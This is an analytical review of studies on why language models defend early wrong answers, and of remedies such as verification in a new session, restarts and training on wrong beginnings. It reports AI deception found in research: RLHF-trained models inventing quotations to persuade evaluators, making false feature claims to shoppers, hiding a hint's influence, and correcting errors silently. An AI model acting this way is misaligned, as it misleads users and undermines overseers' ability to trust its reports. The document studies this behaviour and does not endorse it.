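Raters' preferences affect the language model only if the reward model picks them up. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied four reward models that score solutions to maths problems. They removed or changed parts of the input and measured how much the scores moved. In one test, a language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and the researchers counted how often that solution was right:

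| What the reward model received | Right, solutions by Qwen2.5-Math 7B (best of 16) | Right, solutions by Llama 3.2 1B (best of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
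| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

With Qwen's solutions, removing the question lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while removing the second half of the solution reduced it by 1.9 points, nearly all of the benefit from using a reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem.

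The results for Llama's solutions, which a different reward model scored, support this less well. Removing the question lowered the result by 3.0 points, as much as removing the first half of the solution. Pairing the solutions with the wrong questions eliminated the benefit, so this reward model did use the question when it had one. Removing the question may also have had only a small effect because written solutions often repeat the important numbers from the problem, which lets a reward model check much of the working without the question.

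The results do support the claim that these reward models are sensitive to inconsistencies within a solution. A solution that retracts its early answer has an obvious inconsistency between its beginning and its end, which a consistent defence of a wrong answer avoids. But the developers trained these reward models to predict whether a solution is correct, not whether people like it. If the training data included correct solutions in which an earlier mistake was fixed, the reward models could learn to score "Wait, that's wrong" highly.

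Xu and colleagues didn't score retractions, so their experiment doesn't show whether a defence or a retraction would score higher. A researcher could test this by writing two continuations of the same wrong answer, one defending it and one retracting it, and scoring both with a reward model trained on human ratings.

### A before-and-after experiment

The best-known evidence about the training itself comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The paper compares the same model before and after approval training. The model gave its answer first in both cases.

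The model, Llama 2 7B, received a story or article, a question about it and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. A typical response began "I think Answer B is right" and then gave reasons. The researchers first trained the model on arguments written by people, then continued its training with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of question, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models.

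To measure the effect, they hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and gave them three minutes to judge each response. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could search a passage for evidence but not read all of it.

| Measure | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of responses that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
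| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

The model's own accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times. The increase therefore came from the arguments, not from a switch to more tempting answers.

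Before approval training, the model sometimes undermined its own answer. In one example, it chose B, explained in detail why A was correct, and then made a point in favour of B. The evaluator couldn't tell which answer it was defending. After training, the model chose B again but argued for it throughout, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with what looked like quotations from the article, which included sums in millions and billions of dollars. The evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

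These examples are close to what the hypothesis predicts. Readers can notice that something is wrong when an argument drifts towards the right answer, and in these examples the drift disappeared after training. But Wen and colleagues describe selected examples and don't report how often arguments changed sides. They also didn't ask the model about the claims it had invented in a new session, so it isn't clear whether any were snowballed claims.

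A second experiment, on programming, gave a similar result: evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. A program earned a reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem, which the researchers used instead of human ratings to imitate the way people check code.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in 2025, and it later appeared in ICLR's 2026 blog track.

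During approval training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

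The language model therefore had to guess most of the answers, and the reward model, which couldn't check them, could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. The released version from before approval training already chose B 88.5% of the time. Many of the model's apparent judgements were default guesses, as in the early tests on primes.

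The shortened passages also make the experiment less relevant to snowballing. A model that hasn't seen the part of a story a false claim is about usually has no basis for rejecting that claim in a separate check. Most of this training therefore rewarded the model for defending guesses it couldn't check, which is closer to a knowledge gap than to snowballing.

#### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process inputs that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also rewrote the prompts, and the language model now had to reason before it answered. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original experiment had shown no improvement. (An appendix gives 36% and 70%.)

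The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, the way it had in their rerun of the original code. Either the new model or the new prompts must have prevented that fall, and the critics didn't test the two separately.

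The change in the prompts is especially important here because the original prompts had the model answer first, while the new ones have it reason first. The repaired experiment shows that approval training can make a model more accurate when it has the relevant text and reasons before answering, but it doesn't show what the training does when the model has the text and must answer first.

Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that the remaining errors became easier to spot. At 72%, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and readers might have found those more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we can't tell. They acknowledge this, and that they reran only one of the experiments because each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people,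 but they question how much this happens in ordinary approval training.

#### The original authors' reply

A longer version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the missing passages as part of the design. They argue that real people don't have time to check every response against a long text, so a reward model without the text is a realistic stand-in for a flawed rater. They also say that shortening inputs is common in training software, particularly for companies with less computing power than the leading labs. They never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they stand by their conclusion.

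The point about time is partly persuasive, because the evaluators had only three minutes. But even a hurried reader can search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. In the paper, Wen and colleagues also describe their method as standard, without mentioning that they had shortened or removed the passages.

The human results are still evidence that approval training can make a small model's defence of a wrong answer considerably more persuasive in the extreme case where the judge can't check the facts. It is unknown how much of this effect remains when the judge can check them, or how large the effect is in the models of 2026.

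### Claims that a separate question contradicts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what a model claims with what it indicates when asked separately, which makes their work closer to the snowballing experiment in one respect. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. Their measure is:

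Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The "belief" is the probability the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question. The "claim" is 1 if the model tells a user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. Consistent lying also gives an index near 0, because a liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest person's do.

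The researchers tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after approval training. In 3,600 shopping scenarios, the model acted as an assistant to a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. The model's information could show that the cheapest product had the feature, show that it didn't, or leave it unclear. The customer could see only the price.

| Model's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after |
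|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B. Some of the change came from the model saying yes more often whatever the facts, but its claims also matched the facts less closely. Before training, it was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature that was present than one that was absent, and afterwards the difference was 30 points. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues found that the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than their claims. They conclude that training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

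This shows that approval training can widen the gap between what a model asserts and what it indicates when asked a separate question, but not that the model became more likely to defend a mistake. The false claim about the feature was often the first error in the response, so there was no earlier error for it to support.

Like the missing stories, this is an extreme case, because the customer cannot check anything. Another model sorted the responses by four kinds of misleading language, including unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shopping scenarios, but only 8 to 10 points in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. The trained models and the shopping scenarios came from the same earlier project, so the larger effect may partly reflect training on similar scenarios.

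### Rewarding the whole response or only the answer

Approval training usually scores the whole response, but developers train reasoning models largely with correctness rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is right. These rewards give no credit for making a bad explanation look better. A model that corrects an early wrong answer gets the same reward as one that was right from the beginning.

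As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained their models on correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, while evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had after approval training. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. If this run used the same shortened passages, the missing text can't by itself explain why approval training made the arguments so persuasive, and the reward must have contributed.

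*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares how often existing models acknowledge a misleading hint that changed their answer. Chua and Evans added hints, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base.

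To see whether reward models might be responsible, the researchers took pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, so a reward based only on the answer would score both equally. One response in each pair admitted that the hint had influenced it, and the other gave unrelated reasons. The researchers had no access to the companies' real reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score each response for how well it followed the user's instructions. Leaving out ties, the response that hid the influence scored higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them.

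GPT-4o is not a real reward model, and two of the hints came with instructions not to be biased, which could have justified a lower score for admitting bias. The preference remained for the hints without such instructions. In the formula at the start of this section, a 60% preference was enough to change a model's behaviour dramatically, so a preference of 63% to 71% would be more than enough if real reward models behaved the same way.

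Another result from the study suggests that the reward is not the full explanation. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning, but had not put through R1's reinforcement learning, acknowledged the professor's influence in 48% of cases, while the original almost never did. The text in the training examples can therefore change this behaviour without a new reward, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning examples contain few corrections.

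Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint most relevant to early commitment. In the model's own previous turn, the researchers inserted an answer it wouldn't normally give, then asked it to reconsider. R1 acknowledged the influence in 6% of the cases where this changed its final answer, and a Qwen reasoning model did in 10%. A Gemini reasoning model and the ordinary models never did. So whatever makes reasoning models more open about being influenced by a professor's opinion does little to make them open about being influenced by their own earlier answer.

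#### Correctness rewards have problems too

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't make a model reliable in general. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher rates of hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. The paper also examines 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and traces most of R1's errors to wrong steps in its reasoning.

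*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures confident errors at each stage of training for Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| After predicting text only | about 0.28% |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 1.16% |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 2.79% |
| After training on correctness rewards | 3.83% |

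The third stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Fine-tuning had already quadrupled the rate of confident errors. DPO then more than doubled it, and correctness rewards added another 37%. Approval training is therefore only one of several causes of confident errors.

However, a model can be confident in a wrong answer without defending it. The models' first tokens also became more predictable at each stage. This could strengthen early commitment, because a model that answers first would choose the same wrong answer more consistently, but it doesn't show what the model would write after that answer.

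A reward for the whole response may not affect all of it equally. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) used DPO to reduce hallucinations in reasoning models that take images as input. The training signal covered both the chain of thought and the answer, but the preference for better answers grew faster than the preference for better reasoning, and much of the improvement seemed to come from the answers alone. A model trained this way could learn to give the answers people like while its reasoning changes little, so the two might be less consistent than before.

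### What a direct test would need

None of these studies counted snowballed claims before and after approval training. Wen and colleagues compared the same model at both points and kept the format fixed, but ran no separate checks. Liang and colleagues used something close to a separate check, but their model had no earlier error to defend.

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train a model on school-level maths in two ways. Training it to produce correct reasoning raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%. Training it to check solutions and admit errors reduced false positives from 13.4% to 4.3%. After either kind of training, the model acknowledged errors less often than before, even though the second kind was supposed to teach it to admit them. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in its own output. But their training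 pairs seem to reflect correctness rather than human approval, so the result may be a side effect of preference training in general.

A direct test could combine parts of all these designs:

1. Take the same model immediately before and immediately after approval training, and a third version trained on correctness rewards for the same number of steps.
2. Start each version's response with the same wrong answer, so that differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison.
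3. Let each version continue, and record whether it defends the answer, retracts it or stops.
4. Ask about each supporting claim in a new session, mixed with an equal number of true claims, so that a habit of saying no doesn't look like knowledge.

The main result would be the change in one probability:

effect of training = P(snowballed claim | wrong answer, after) − P(snowballed claim | wrong answer, before)

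Such a test needn't be large. If the true rates were 70% before training and 80% after, about 300 wrong answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Approval training could change how a model responds to the separate check. A more agreeable model might accept a false claim because the question mentions it. The count of snowballed claims would then fall even if the model had become more likely to defend its mistakes. Having the versions with and without approval training check each other's claims as well as their own would reveal this.

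Researchers would also need to start some responses with correct answers, to see whether a version that retracts more is simply less sure of all its answers, right or wrong. The three untreated models that Yang and Jia tested retracted few answers, but between 77% and 99% of those retracted were wrong. If training changed the number of retractions, researchers could use this percentage to tell whether the model had become better at recognising its mistakes or just more willing to back down.

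Like Tülu 3, Zephyr 7B is available in versions from before and after preference training. Comparing them could show whether preference training makes a model defend its errors more often. But most of the ratings in Zephyr's preference data, a collection called UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people, so testing the effect of human approval would require a model trained on human ratings.

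## Ways to break the commitment

An early wrong answer causes further errors because it stays in the prefix, the text the model continues from. Reasoning-first prompts are meant to keep the answer from appearing too early, while adding "Wait" or fine-tuning on corrections makes a model more likely to retract it. Developers can also hide the answer while the model checks its claims, delete it and restart, train the model to recover from bad beginnings, or have it diagnose its errors in a fixed format.

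### Checking claims without the original answer

The separate check can be a remedy as well as a measuring tool. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure around it:

1. The model drafts a response.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
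4. It writes a new response that takes the answers into account.

In one example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

If the draft is still in the prefix during step 3, a false claim in it makes the same claim more likely in the reply. Running step 3 in a new session, without the draft, removes this influence.

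Dhuliawala and colleagues compared these versions on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta:

| Version | Claims with support | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Check with each question in its own session | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

This helps distinguish two effects that Zhang's experiment combined, since its separate check both hid the earlier answer and gave the model an easier task. Here, the model answered simple questions both with and without the draft in view. Asking the questions added 4.9 percentage points, and hiding the draft added another 2.9, less than a fifth of the total improvement. Having the model compare its replies with the draft added the most, 7.7 points.

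Multiplying the columns gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported claims per draft, compared with 8.8 and 3.5 after the full procedure. The procedure removed about half of the unsupported claims and few of the supported ones. It removed a larger share of correct answers when the task was to list people in a given profession from a given city. The most accurate version reduced the wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the right names from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third. The procedure also needs many more model calls, although the separate questions can run in parallel.

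The wording of the questions may matter too. On a harder set of 55 list questions, 22% of the names in the final answers were right when the model checked itself with open questions, and 19% when it used yes/no questions. The difference is small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

#### Reviewing in a new session

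Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a simpler version on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. He took 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had Claude review them:

| What the reviewer could see | F1 score | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a new session | 28.6 | 27.1% |
| The whole session that produced the piece | 27.1 | 28.3% |
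| The piece and the original request, in a new session | 23.8 | 21.8% |
| The whole session plus an earlier review | 21.7 | 22.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). Song first reported an advantage over both, but the advantage over a single review disappeared when he later excluded one of the single-review runs. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so he couldn't confirm that they came from the model.

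Language also complicates the comparison, because Claude reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one. A review in a new session takes only about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical production session, but it is a weak safeguard on its own because every method missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

Other evidence suggests that the original conversation biases a model's review of its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate their own code as more correct in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one.

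### One check that works and one that doesn't

GPT-4 told Zhang and colleagues that 9791 is not prime because it equals 13 times 751. (13 times 751 is 9763.) A full check and revision would go like this:

1. Extract the claims. The factorisation implies that 13 and 751 both divide 9791.
2. Ask about each one in a new session. GPT-4 said that 9791 is not divisible by 13, and also that it is not divisible by 751.
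3. Compare the replies with the original response. Either "no" is enough to refute the factorisation.
4. Revise. GPT-4 would have to withdraw the factorisation and look again at whether 9791 is prime.

Zhang and colleagues stopped after the third step because they were only testing whether GPT-4 would reject its own claims. The fourth step is harder than it may seem, because refuting one factorisation doesn't prove that 9791 is prime. The number could have other factors, so the model would still have to do the trial divisions or run a program that does them. Otherwise it could keep its wrong answer and invent another pair of factors.

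A better question would also ask for the remainder. Dividing 9791 by 13 leaves 2, and dividing it by 751 leaves 28. A model could answer "no" to both of GPT-4's questions out of habit, but it couldn't get the remainders that way.

The same procedure fails for Willis Smith, a North Carolina senator. GPT-4 invented a Dartmouth degree for him and then confirmed it in a new session. Comparing the two answers would reveal no conflict, so the revised response would repeat the error, and a user who knew about the check would have more reason to believe it.

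GPT-4 did not reject its supporting claim for 165 of its 1,251 wrong answers, including 112 of the 435 about senators. Open questions, such as where Smith had studied, might have caught some of these errors because they don't name a college. If GPT-4 lacked the fact, though, only an outside source could have helped. *Chain-of-Verification* has the same limit, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without external data the method can confirm wrong responses.

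### Asking the question again

The simplest way to remove a wrong answer is to discard it and ask the original question again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on small coding models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models had 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries after a failure. For each retry, a model received either the task alone or the task with its failed program and different kinds of feedback:

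| Model | Task alone | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Failed program and test results | The same, plus a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they couldn't see their earlier attempt. When they could, they often copied it. Across the three models, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% when the models started afresh. Showing the models the test results didn't help measurably more than only telling them the program was wrong. Starting afresh also used the fewest tokens. The 1.5B model wrote 63,000 tokens that way and 345,000 when it had to diagnose each failure first.

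The penalty for seeing a failed program was smaller for models with better first attempts. It was 13.8 points for the weakest model, from the DeepSeek family, and 1.9 points for the 7B model in the table. It may be negligible for the best models of late 2026.

Starting over worked here because tests could show when a program was right. Without a test, a user who asks a model three separate times whether a number is prime and gets "no", "yes" and "no" still has to work out which answer to believe.

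### Cutting back to the wrong commitment

A complete restart also throws away any correct work. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep that work by finding where the reasoning went wrong and deleting only what came after.

The researchers split each chain of thought into paragraphs and had another model, GLM-4.7, find the first paragraph with a wrong commitment. The commitment could be a false assumption, an unjustified leap or a bad simplification, but it had to severely restrict the later reasoning. In one geometry problem, for example, the model assumed without justification that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. The researchers called a commitment a thinking trap if later checks and alternative approaches never fixed it.

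On a set of hard maths problems, 89% of 484 failed attempts contained a trap. The share ranged from 93% for the smallest of four reasoning models to 80% for the largest. These figures probably overstate how common traps are in general, because the researchers chose difficult problems and GLM-4.7, which judged the attempts, had access to the right answers. It was also instructed to identify exactly one trap, though it could report none. Two people checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 93%.

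A small model then learned from GLM-4.7's labels to look for traps without knowing the right answer. For each attempt, it predicted where the trap was and how likely the model solving the problem was to escape unaided. If the chance was below 60%, the software deleted everything from the trap onwards and had the solving model continue from there. At 10% or below, it also made that model's word choices more random or added an instruction to rethink the problem.

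| Model | Average accuracy without restarts | With restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Averaged over five maths and science benchmarks, restarting helped the 8B model most and slightly hurt the largest one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model's reasoning is often nearly right, so a restart can discard useful work. Over all four models, restarting increased the number of tokens by 31%.

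The restart point made a large difference. GPT-OSS 20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it restarted just before the trap, 6.7% when it restarted from one of its own later attempts to check or change its approach, and 4.3% when it restarted from a random point. This supports the idea that the wrong commitment caused some of the failures. But more than four fifths of the restarts from before the trap still failed, so many of these problems were probably too hard for the model.

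Two other papers report the same pattern. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B often recovered when it resumed its failed attempts at AIME problems from an early point, but its success rate dropped sharply at later points and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes an example where a model continued from the first 75% of a failed attempt and followed a similar wrong path.

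Cutting back the chain of thought requires access to it, and many companies hide it. A developer who controls training could instead teach the model to restart by itself. *Re²* (2026) proposes doing this with reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to recover

A model that has practised on wrong beginnings might not need outside software to remove them. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this practice. They originally wanted to get more out of maths problems that had become too easy to teach the model anything.

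In one study, researchers had a model try each of 7,500 problems 128 times and kept the 2,147 problems that it got right 121 to 127 times. For each of these, they took a wrong attempt and cut it at nine lengths. They chose the length from which the model succeeded about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there, rewarding correct final answers.

Training on problems that came with wrong beginnings raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong beginnings added only 0.1 points. Training on an equal number of new, harder problems added 3.4 points, almost as much as training with the wrong beginnings.

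Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, but the training had a cost when the model started well. The researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts at 131 problems:

| Beginning | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| From a wrong attempt | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| From a right attempt | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The trained model was 8.6 points better after a wrong beginning and 4.8 points worse after a right one. It seems to have become more likely to depart from its earlier text, whether or not that text was wrong. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. That is fair for their benchmarks, because the model writes its own beginning there and its overall accuracy went up. They tested only one small model, and only on maths, so it is unknown whether the training harms other abilities.

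Finding rare failures also takes a lot of compute, because it requires many attempts per problem. A version that used less compute cut every wrong attempt in half instead of testing different lengths, and it did nearly as well, at 44.3%.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover from wrong beginnings written by a weaker model. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 42.2% for a 4B model and from 43.0% to 44.9% for an 8B one. Using beginnings from the weaker model's correct attempts instead lowered accuracy to 36.6% for the 4B model and 39.6% for the 8B one. The benefit therefore came from practice at recovering, not from having part of the response already written. However, the 4B model's responses during training were nearly twice as long as with ordinary reinforcement learning, averaging 1,843 tokens compared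 with 974.

### A fixed format for reflection

Another approach leaves the mistake in the context but makes the model reflect on it in a strict format. If a model uses free-form reflection to justify its mistake, a strict format might prevent that. Zhou (2026) tested this in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, using Qwen3-8B on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph.

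After each wrong answer, the model had to reflect and try again, up to five attempts. It reflected in ordinary prose in one condition, while in the other, software restricted it to choosing one of five types of error and writing a rule to correct it. The types included looking in the wrong paragraph, making a faulty inference and giving the answer in the wrong format. The model had to report the earliest serious error, so that it would correct the cause and not a later symptom.

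The strict format lowered accuracy on 100 questions from 50% with free reflection to 38%. The model correctly answered 11 questions that it had got wrong with free reflection, but missed 23 that it had got right. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence isn't conclusive (p = 0.059). Zhou had selected the questions by how well free reflection had done on them, so the 50% partly reflects that choice.

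In 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, the model blamed the format of its answer. On 58 questions, it then repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Each diagnosis became part of the prompt for the next attempt, so a wrong one led the model to adjust its wording and leave the real error in place. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing". Under the strict format, the model stopped writing long justifications of an early error and instead wrote short, repetitive diagnoses that missed it. Zhou didn't ask the model about the diagnoses in a new session, so it isn't clear whether any were snowballed claims.

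Some of these diagnoses were right, because the scoring required an exact match. The model lost a point for answering "Three" when the expected answer was "three centuries". When it reflected in prose, it recognised that its wording was the problem but gave the same answer again. With the strict format, it wrote a rule to answer "Three centuries" and succeeded. The format worked well for shallow errors, but it gave the model an easy label to choose when the error was deeper.

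A simpler correction format may keep a mistaken diagnosis out of the text the model continues from. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model marks the end of each step as it reasons and later gives the number of the step that contains an error. It doesn't have to classify the error. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the earlier steps.

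### Open retractions and silent fixes

A better final answer is enough if nobody has seen the first one. But if a user has already read that 9791 is not prime, a new response that calls it prime leaves the user with two conflicting answers. An open retraction would identify the false claim and withdraw it. The remedies differ in whether they produce one:

| Remedy | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|
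| Chain-of-Verification | The final response can drop or replace the false claim without mentioning it. |
| Review in a new session | The reviewer lists the errors it finds, and someone still has to correct them. |
| Asking again or cutting back | The software deletes the mistake, so the model has nothing to retract. |
| Training on wrong beginnings | The mistake stays in the text, and the model may move on without acknowledging it. |
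| Fixed-format reflection | The model has to name an error, but it can name the wrong one. |

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how a model can recover from a wrong start without retracting it. The problem was to add up all the possible enrolments of a school that has between 150 and 200 students and can divide them equally into six sections when one is absent. The wrong beginning included only 193 and 199 and gave their sum, 392. The model continued with "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", found all nine possible numbers and gave the right total, 1,575. It never stated that 392 was wrong. The reward depended on the final answer, so admitting the mistake would not have increased it.

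Models can be trained to admit their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on examples that contain a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right answer. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) similarly trains a model on puzzles to write an explicit backtrack command when its current path breaks the rules, and then to resume from an earlier valid step with a short record of the failed path. The model writes this retraction in its reasoning, so users will see it only if the application shows that reasoning.
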